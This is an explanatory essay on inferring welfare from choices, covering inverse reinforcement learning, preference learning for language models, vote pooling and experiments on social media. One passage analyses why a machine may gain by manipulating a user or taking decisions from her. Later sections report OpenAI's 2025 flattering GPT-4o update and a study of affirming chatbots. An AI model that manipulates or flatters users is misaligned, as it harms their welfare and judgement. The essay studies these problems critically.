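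Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he has one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to have that pair, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the pair. Either aim explains her choice, even though the two are exact opposites in this game.

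We could find out which by looking inside Alice's head to see whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's face, but only if we already knew what her brain processes represented. More practically, we could watch her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she then throws away winning hands, we would conclude that she wants him to win. This test is sensible, but it assumes that people with full information and an easy decision usually get what they want. That assumption is one of the most useful proposed so far, but observing Alice can't confirm it.

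### When the model of behaviour is wrong

In practice, researchers assume a model of behaviour, so they need to know what happens when the model is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a mathematical theory of this that covers the three most common models: that people always act optimally, that they follow the maximum entropy rule, and that they follow a logistic rule that treats departures from the best action as noise. For each model, they work out which reward functions are consistent with a given policy, and exactly how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred rewards lead to faulty conclusions. They consider some error in the model inevitable, because a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would solve many of the main problems of psychology.

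An observer who misjudges a person's patience can get her tastes backwards. Suppose Rosa stays in on 73% of her tired evenings and b is 1. Staying in must then be worth 1 more to her than going out, counting both tonight and its effect on tomorrow. The observer assumes that tomorrow counts half as much to her as today, and that being rested tomorrow is worth 4 more than being tired, so staying in gains her 2 from tomorrow. He concludes that, for tonight alone, she prefers going out by 1. But if Rosa ignores tomorrow, the whole difference comes from tonight, and she prefers staying in by 1.

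Skalse and Abate cite experiments that support this. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that the results can be catastrophic when the observer is wrong about which options a person had. Economists face the same problem in interpreting the choice of the man who ate at one pizzeria because he thought the other was closed.

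The most direct remedy is to build known human failings into the model. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but there is a lot of evidence that they give extra weight to the immediate present. Owain Evans and colleagues developed a method for inferring the preferences of people who discount this way, and others have done the same for people who dislike risk. With such a model, a researcher can infer that a man who plans an early night and then stays up until two does not simply like staying up, but calling the late night a bias is still the researcher's judgment.

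Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate b, the reliability of an agent's choices, together with the agent's rewards instead of fixing b in advance. Their method starts from a range of plausible values for each. They report that the policies it recommended earned considerably more than the observed agent had, measured by the agent's own rewards. This result is encouraging because it shows that a machine can sometimes learn an agent's goals from imperfect behaviour. But the starting range for b contains only positive numbers, which rules out the possibility that the agent was pursuing the opposite of its rewards.

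In some settings, people's aims are obvious enough to assume. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. Under that assumption, the players' choices of where to serve reveal what they believe about their chances, and the researchers attribute poor choices to distorted beliefs. It's harder to find an equally safe assumption about how someone wants to spend her evenings. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data in one step and the rewards in another, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical difficulties.

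### Predicting, imitating and acting for someone

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the inferred rewards are for. A company that only wants to predict taxi drivers' routes could use either of Rosa's two reward tables equally well, at least while conditions stay the same. It could do just as well with a table that had every sign reversed, if that table were paired with a planner that seeks low rewards.

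Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that imitation doesn't require the correct rewards either. They assume that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed, distance from other cars and time spent on the hard shoulder, with unknown weights. If a machine drives so that each feature adds up to the same total as it does for the human driver, the weighted sum is also the same, whatever the weights are. The machine therefore does about as well as the driver by her own standards, even if nobody learns the weights.

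Imitation also copies a person's mistakes. A program that imitated the employees who chose dominated health plans would sign people up for dominated health plans. Anyone who wants the machine to do better than the person has to know what she was trying to achieve. Skalse and Abate therefore distinguish imitation, where the inferred rewards only have to be useful, from attempts to learn someone's true preferences, where they have to be right.

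The welfare step comes when someone uses the inferred rewards to say what would be better for the person, or builds a machine to bring that about. Economists take this step with these models too. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel. The simulation predicted more tax revenue and less pollution, which are claims about what people would do. It also found that most citizens would be better off, which assumes that the preferences behind their car purchases measure their welfare.

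Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts economists, who infer people's objectives mainly to understand the world, with reinforcement learning researchers, who mainly aim to act in it. When a machine acts on an inferred reward, there is no later stage at which an economist can add caveats. Google Maps already uses IRL. Rawat and Rust report that its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the quality of the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%. If a good route is one that travellers would have taken anyway, this improvement shows better prediction. To conclude that travellers are better off, one would also have to assume that they knew about the alternatives and chose well among them.

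Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from 2016, describes a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same score, which depends on the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function at the start. The robot therefore has a reason to watch her, ask questions, and avoid drastic actions while it is uncertain. She has a reason to teach it, perhaps by demonstrating a task more slowly and clearly than she would alone. This improves on a machine that treats its first estimate as final. But the framework assumes that the robot should maximise her reward function on her behalf, and the robot still needs a model of behaviour to learn that function.

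The different explanations of the logistic rule now lead to opposite advice. Suppose Rosa orders lunch A on 73% of days and lunch B on the rest. Her robot assumes that b is 1 and concludes that A is better by 1 on average. It considers ordering A for her every day. Setting the average value of B at zero, the results are:

| Why Rosa sometimes picks B | Her average reward if she chooses | If the robot always orders A |
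|---|---|---|
| She has a reason that day which the robot can't see | 1.31 | 1 |
| She makes a mistake | 0.73 | 1 |

The 1.31 is ln(e¹ + e⁰), from Rawat and Rust's formula for the average value of the best option when the hidden reasons follow the Gumbel distribution. By taking over, the robot makes Rosa worse off if she has such reasons, but better off if she is making mistakes. Her orders are the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell from them alone whether to interfere. It could ask her, and a cooperative robot would, but it would then have to decide how far to trust her answer.

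A robot that learned someone's rewards perfectly might still not make her life better by acting on them. Sen's donor, for example, would have approved if her robot had donated her $100 to the campaign against torture, but she might not have been better off.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the more troubling possibility that a machine may change the behaviour it is learning from. Suppose it shows someone manipulative advertisements and she buys the products. She may be rational and want them, or her wants may be the same as before and the advertisements may have overridden her judgment. Both accounts fit all her behaviour, including what she does after seeing the advertisements, so the machine again needs a normative assumption to tell them apart.

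The machine may have an incentive to override her even if it thinks she is very unlikely to really come to want what it makes her pursue. Suppose that, by her original rewards, leaving her alone is worth 10 and manipulating her is worth 9.9. If she does come to want what the machine makes her pursue, manipulation is worth 100, because the machine can pick something easy to supply. If the machine gives this a probability of only 1%, manipulation has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8, which is more than the 10 from leaving her alone. And if she is prone to mistakes, the machine can gain by taking decisions away from her even when it is certain of her original rewards, since it would pursue them more effectively than she does.

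## Learning rewards from people's comparisons, from 2017

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from what people do, but developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly ask people for judgements instead. Most people can say which of two paragraphs is better, though hardly anyone can give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score. Rawat credits Paul Christiano and colleagues with showing in 2017 that a program could learn from such comparisons without anyone writing down a reward function. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard approach for the leading AI models.

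A comparison is a kind of choice, so developers who want their models to benefit users must again infer welfare from choice. They have to get from "raters chose answer A" to "answer A is better for the people who will read it".

### From two answers to a trained model

Long Ouyang and colleagues set out the usual sequence in 2022. They began with a model that had learned to predict text and had then practised on a small set of good answers. The rest of the training goes as follows:

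1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, usually a paid rater, says which is better.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score, to a large collection of these judgements.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly.

The third step uses the logistic choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, with b set to 1. This rule, called the Bradley-Terry model in this field, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first.

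The developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual judgements as probable as possible. For each judgement they compute a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the formula gave to what the rater said, and they minimise the average. Suppose raters preferred A in 73 comparisons out of 100:

| Gap between the scores | Predicted share preferring A | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
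| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.67 |

The best gap is 1. A real reward model computes its scores from the text of the answers, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

In the fourth step, the developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without it, the language model would drift towards strange answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

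new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/λ).

Suppose the model used to give answers A and B equally often, and A's score is higher by 1. If λ is 0.5, the model will now give A 88% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it will give A more than 99.9% of the time, although 27% of raters preferred B. The weaker the penalty, the more often everyone gets the answer that the majority preferred.

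In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula so that the reward for an answer equals λ × ln(new probability/old probability) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request. The constant cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Developers can then adjust the language model directly until its probabilities fit the raters' judgements. In the example with λ at 0.5, A's probability rose from 50% to 88% while B's fell to 12%, which implies the same reward gap of 1. The method makes training much simpler, but it still assumes that raters choose by the logistic rule from hidden scores.

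The constant that cancels matters for welfare. Comparisons can show how far apart two answers are but not how good either is, so they can't rule out that the user would have been better off with neither.

### Whose choice it is, and for whom

Dana has felt well for months and asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. One answer congratulates her and says she can probably stop. The other explains that the tablets may be why she feels well, and that she should talk to her doctor first. A paid rater, following guidelines that put safe medical advice first, picks the cautious answer.

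The rater takes no tablets and will never meet Dana. He may even have found the cautious answer tedious. His choice shows only that he thinks that answer fits the guidelines better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. Raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and a machine learns to approximate those standards from their judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think developers misdescribe their work when they say it aligns AI with human preferences. Sen had complained of a similar confusion between two meanings of "preferred".

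The developers can conclude that the cautious answer is better for Dana only if they assume that the rater applied the guidelines correctly and that the guidelines favour what is good for people in her position. They don't have to assume that he was seeking his own benefit, so Sen's objection about commitment doesn't apply. But the traditional arguments for deferring to choice don't apply either, because the life in question is Dana's and she knows more about it than the rater does. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the guidelines.

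Now suppose Dana sees the congratulatory answer in the chatbot and clicks thumbs-up. This time the person judging is the person affected, and she is probably thinking of herself. She is the best judge of whether the answer was clear and dealt with what she asked. However, she saw only one answer, so her click doesn't compare it with another. She also clicked long before she could find out what stopping the tablets would do to her. In Bernheim's terms, her judgement that the answer was pleasant to read is direct, while her judgement that it will do her good is indirect, and here it is badly informed. She may have clicked because the answer told her what she hoped to hear, and experimenters have since tested this possibility.

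Feedback from users therefore fits the traditional premises better than feedback from raters, but it isn't always the better guide. Dana's click is a better guide than any rater's opinion to the tone of a birthday message. But when she asks about her tablets, a rater with sound medical guidelines is more likely than she is to pick the answer that is good for her.

### What pooling does to disagreement

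A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the judgements of raters who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this as a voting problem. Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to someone who wants comments on a short story. Sixty prefer the blunt reply, then the gentle one, then the vague one. The other forty prefer the gentle reply, then the vague one, then the blunt one.

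| Reply | Beats blunt | Beats gentle | Beats vague | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The gentle reply gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the blunt one. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer the gentle reply to the blunt one, but only 40% do.

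This happens because the reward ranks replies by their average win rate, as the Borda count does in voting. Halpern and colleagues prove this for the ideal case, in which the data are unlimited and each reply can have any score. When the penalty is as small as possible, the formula's average predicted win rate for each reply equals the reply's actual average win rate. Since the predicted average rises with the reply's score, a reply with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

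The Borda rule ranks replies that most people find acceptable above replies that some love and others hate. That may be a sensible policy for comments on short stories, but developers who fit a reward model may not realise that the formula commits them to it. Small changes in procedure can reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace a split vote with the majority's choice before fitting. The blunt reply would then win both its contests and come first. It would also come first if the sample included three rewordings of it that raters liked equally well. Its average win rate would fall to 54%, but the gentle reply's would fall to 52%, even though no rater's preferences had changed. This is a practical problem because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers that have many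 near-copies.

Actual reward models can do worse, because one formula has to score every answer, and adjusting it to fit some comparisons changes its scores for other answers. Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the best-fitting formula can rank answer A below answer B even though every rater preferred A.

### The same votes with different welfare

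Set aside these difficulties and consider only the blunt and gentle replies, which split the raters 60 to 40. Assume for the moment that each person's reward measures her welfare, and that a unit of it counts the same for everyone. Here are two populations that would vote in exactly this way:

| | 60 people who prefer blunt | 40 people who prefer gentle | Total effect of giving everyone the blunt reply instead of the gentle one |
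|---|---|---|---|
| First population | Each gains 1 | Each loses 1 | +20 |
| Second population | Each gains 1 | Each loses 5 | −140 |

The blunt reply is better overall for the first population and much worse for the second, but a developer who sees only the votes can't tell which population cast them.

The problem remains even if we allow for random variation in people's answers. Under the logistic rule, someone for whom the gap is 5 picks her favourite 99.3% of the time, and someone for whom it is 10 picks hers 99.995% of the time. The second has twice as much at stake, but the two vote almost identically. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled votes fail to determine total welfare under any choice rule in which the chance of choosing an option isn't proportional to the gap.

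The possible loss is large. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and b again measures how closely choices follow rewards. Paul Gölz and colleagues proved that when b is large and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/b of the best possible total welfare. If b is 20, that is roughly a tenth. Choosing the answer with the highest average win rate can guarantee at most about half as much. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the 2/b limit by looking for a model whose answers raters would prefer to any other model's at least half the time. These are worst cases, and most requests to a chatbot probably divide people far less.

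With only one comparison from each rater, researchers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out the mix of tastes. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. Choices alone can't show that a unit of reward is worth the same to different people, and response times don't establish this either.

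It also doesn't establish that the rewards measure welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that people choose by the logistic rule according to their utility, and they define the welfare a person gets from a model as the utility its decisions produce for her. The step from rewards to welfare is therefore true by definition. They apply the method to people's choices about who should receive a donated kidney, how a charity should distribute food, and whom to save in trolley problems, where a runaway tram will kill someone whatever happens. By this measure, a person who thinks that younger patients should get kidneys first would be better off whenever a younger patient got one. Like Abigail's preference about the Senate, hers is about other people's lives. The method is useful for studying how to reconcile such opinions, but "welfare" is a misleading name for what it adds up.

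### Three criticisms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, attacks the link between preference and welfare. He considers an AI system that does whatever a person's behaviour reveals she prefers, and sees no reason why such preferences should have authority over what it does. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have been deprived also learn to want little, so a system that served their preferences would help to keep them deprived. For example, a woman who has never had a fair employer might give a high rating to advice to accept an unfair wage.

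Some mistakes, including Dana's, would be corrected by using the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed and reasoned well. But Gabriel, following David Hume, holds that someone can be well informed and reason well while having any aim, including a cruel one. His objections apply most strongly to feedback from users. Guidelines for raters can forbid help with malicious requests, but they can't prevent raters' own low expectations from affecting their ratings.

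Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question the earlier step of inferring a preference from a choice, because the rater's verdict isn't his own preference as a user. They distinguish a person's preferences about her own welfare from her preferences all things considered. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting these answers equally makes sense if the aim is to please users in the short run, but less sense if the aim is to find out what they think the chatbot should do, since many may believe that authors have a right to refuse.

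They accept learned rewards for some tasks. For groceries, travel plans or maths homework, people know roughly how to trade cost against quality or speed against comfort, and one score can represent the result. A score learned from one such task is a poor guide to a person's life as a whole. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard. If someone were deciding between two careers, a good assistant would help her understand the options without pretending to know which was better.

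The third criticism is that researchers assume a record of which answer people picked contains what those people care about. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, for which they read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. They add that many of the datasets ask raters to pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers.

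These percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues searched for work that cited four influential papers, mainly about training from human feedback, so preferences were likely to dominate. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is not far above chance when the answer is the same for most papers. The percentages also reflect how researchers describe their work, and if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, some of those papers rely on standards such as harmlessness but call them preferences. Still, if researchers seldom define their goal, they will find it hard to tell whether they have reached it.

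### Replies, and the move to written principles

A developer can reply that a reward model need only improve a chatbot's behaviour. If people get clearer and safer answers after the training, nobody has to show that the scores measure anyone's welfare. This is a good reply to anyone who says the method can't work without a theory of value. Its weakness is that developers have to measure the improvement, and they often do so with more comparisons by similar raters. Other measures can give different results. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model did worse on several standard benchmarks after the training.

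Developers can also point out that they already use more than raw preferences. They give raters guidelines on what to look for, and some companies have written down standards for the model itself. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a short list of principles. It then compares answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replace human judgements of harmlessness in training. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues reported that labels from an ordinary language model worked about as well as human ones for training on summaries and dialogue.

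This answers part of the criticism, since principles can rule out malicious and self-destructive requests. But when a machine makes the comparisons, the developers haven't observed anyone's choice. As Rawat points out, the finished model's preferences then come from the machine that did the labelling rather than from a sample of people. The argument that users benefit depends on the principles and on how well the machine applies them.

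Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, combine AI labels with human ones. Their method uses a language model to predict most people's judgements from their profiles and works out where a limited number of real labels would help most. In tests on invented people with artificial preferences, obtaining the true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75 to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on true ones. They call the method "welfare-aware", but welfare here means how accurately the labels match each person's preferences. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, observe that the wish to make users better off motivates alignment research, but that researchers haven't made welfare an explicit design principle.

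The hardest reply for the critics to answer is that every alternative needs someone to choose the values. Gabriel accepts this and thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles when people disagree, rather than to discover the true moral theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They suggest, for instance, giving more weight to people a harmful answer would hurt most, or giving authors a veto over copying. But somebody would have to decide who has a stake, and a company might decide in its own favour. Economists who deferred to consumers worried that officials might do the same.

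However, pooled comparisons don't avoid the problem, because somebody chose the raters, wrote their guidelines and decided how to combine their votes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their training aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. An argument for deferring to users' own choices gives little support to deferring to that group. Published principles at least let users see what they disagree with.

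### When a learned reward supports a claim about welfare

Rawat concludes that fitting a model to preferences is welfare analysis only if the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning there are grounds for treating it as what drove people's choices. Even then, the comparisons determine only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of answer people compared. When several people supply the comparisons, the reward also depends on the rule for combining them.

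A tutoring program could meet these requirements fairly well. Suppose each student studies two similar topics, each with a different style of explanation, takes a test on both, and then says which style helped more. She is judging what helped her, she knows her test results, and the program will go on to write explanations much like the ones she compared. If the developers fit a separate reward model for each student, they don't have to combine different students' judgments. The scores from a student's model would be good evidence of which explanations serve her better. They would not show whether she was better off with the program than with a human teacher or an hour outdoors, because she never compared it with either.

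## Experiments on whether users benefit from what they choose

The tutoring program's developers can check a student's choice against her test results, but most online choices have no such check. A social media company knows that a user watched a video, and a chatbot developer knows that a user clicked thumbs-up, but neither knows what the user thought of the video or the response a month later. Some researchers also measure something else, such as users' mood, their satisfaction with their friends, or what they say they want to see. None of these measures is welfare itself, so when one conflicts with what people choose, we still have to ask which is better evidence of their welfare.

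### Paying people to leave Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported higher well-being than users who stayed on Facebook. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

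Economists usually treat the payment someone demands for giving up Facebook as a measure of what it is worth to her, just as they use consumer's surplus to measure what a price cut on coffee is worth. After a month off Facebook, people in the experiment valued it less than before and used it much less. Allcott and colleagues infer that the usual method may overstate Facebook's benefit. One explanation is that people had overestimated how much they would miss it. Another is that the month away weakened a habit, so that Facebook really was worth less to them afterwards. The drop in valuations fits both explanations, but the original valuation was a mistake only if the first is correct.

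Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report two larger experiments in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. According to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*, more than 35,000 people took part, and the researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. In each experiment, one group stayed off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and the control group for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

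These are small improvements. A gain of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional health to about the 52nd. Northeastern University puts the effects at roughly 15 to 22% of what the average psychological intervention achieves. The effects may also vary by age and sex, since exploratory analysis suggests that the Facebook result comes from people over 35 and the Instagram result from women under 25.

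### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Someone can be unhappy with a platform and still be right to stay on it if all her friends are there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this possibility with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student for the lowest payment she would accept to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a standard procedure that gives people no reason to misstate the amount. They then asked what she would accept if all the participating students at her university were leaving too. Finally, they asked her to choose between everyone leaving, including her, and nobody leaving, and measured how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to leave.

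| Users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted for leaving when the others leave too | $40 | $36 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 64% | 48% |

The first and third rows can be combined by measuring welfare relative to a campus without TikTok. The average user is $28 worse off when she and everyone else are on the app. If she alone left, she would lose another $59, making her $87 worse off. She therefore keeps the app, which is the better choice for her as long as everyone else stays on it.

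Here the inference from choice to welfare can fail even without false beliefs or weak will. The student may understand her options and choose the best one for herself, but each day she can only choose between using TikTok while others use it and staying off while others use it. An economist who concludes from her choice that TikTok makes her better off is comparing it with a campus without TikTok, an option she never had. The same inference is safer for coffee, because a shopper who gives it up loses nothing when her neighbours keep drinking it.

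To check whether the students just disliked technology companies or watching other people stare at their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps. People placed a large positive value on those apps' existence. The most common reason users gave for staying on TikTok or Instagram was fear of missing out. Students without an account would pay even more than users for the others to leave, $67 on average for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

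The experiment depends on students taking the mass departure seriously. The researchers promised to carry it out if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so disbelief probably didn't create the result. The version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025 reaches the same conclusion. However, the evidence still consists of choices, which students made by predicting how much they would like a campus without TikTok. Few of them can have experienced one, so they may have overestimated or underestimated how much they would like it.

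### Tweets that hold attention and tweets that people want

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies and viewing time. Companies that rank this way treat attention as a revealed preference. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

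In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking of tweets with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

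Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the most recent political tweets (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). They also made readers angrier (0.27) and a little happier (0.12), so engagement ranking seems to select for strong feelings in general.

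Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses their tweets. Its choices fit reasonably well with what people say they want on most subjects, but not on politics. Milli and colleagues took only one snapshot of each person's feed, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. The readers' feelings may not have lasted. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that measured polarisation for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm.

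### Two selves with one account

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to explain how a company that cared only about its users' welfare could still go wrong. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will take it away.

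In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account what the impulsive self is likely to do there.

Four numbers describe a visit:

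- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. In the second, she would like to leave but keeps getting hooked. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

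expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher q makes visits longer and better, provided that v is greater than W. A higher p makes them longer and worse. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
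| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

The company can observe the number of items but not their value. Both changes raise the average visit from five items to nine, so they would look equally good in an experiment that measured only the length of visits. If the company kept raising p, visits would lengthen until they averaged ten items, at p = 5/6. A visit would then be worth nothing to the user's reflective self. If p rose any further, she would stop coming, and the company would suddenly lose one of its heaviest users.

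Content that is hard to put down isn't always bad in this model, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v is 2 + 0.8p instead of a constant 2. The value of a visit then rises from 5 when p is zero to a peak of 6 when p is one half, and falls as p increases further. A company would need to know how the two qualities are related in its own content before it could tell whether longer visits were better for users.

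Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection about Joe in the cafeteria applies here too, since a man who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might say that his reflective self is too strict. But the model's main result needs only the weaker assumption that the user does some viewing she herself would rather have skipped. In that case, the time she spends watching is not a reliable measure of what she got from it.

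Her decision to open the app looks like better evidence, because in the model only the reflective self makes it. Milli and colleagues mention that other researchers built a recommender system on this idea. It estimates what people value on reflection from when they return to a platform. This could fail for people like the students in Bursztyn's study. Many of them kept using TikTok because their friends did, so their frequent returns didn't show that they were glad it existed.

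### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update's training included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

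User feedback then misled OpenAI a second time. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the users' approval. It sided with the users and later described this as "the wrong call".

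Dana's thumbs-up for the answer about her blood-pressure tablets is a small example of the same problem. But OpenAI's update is weaker evidence about welfare than it may seem. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks. It also didn't report what happened to the people who used the model. It judged that the update was bad for them from its own written standards and the model's responses. Finding out whether flattery leaves people worse off would take experiments that follow them afterwards.

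### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran such an experiment with 1,364 people. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral, or challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot. Every other day for three weeks, participants in the chatbot groups discussed a personal matter with it, such as a relationship or a career decision.

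People who used the affirming chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. But they ended up less satisfied with their offline social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the affirming group felt no better understood by those people than the neutral group did.

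In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of the participants, 54.6% picked the affirming chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Together these results suggest that most people would choose the chatbot that leaves them less content with their friends. However, the people who chose were not the people the researchers followed for three weeks, so we don't know whether those who like flattery most are the ones it harms. The difference of 0.19 points is also modest, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure as exploratory.

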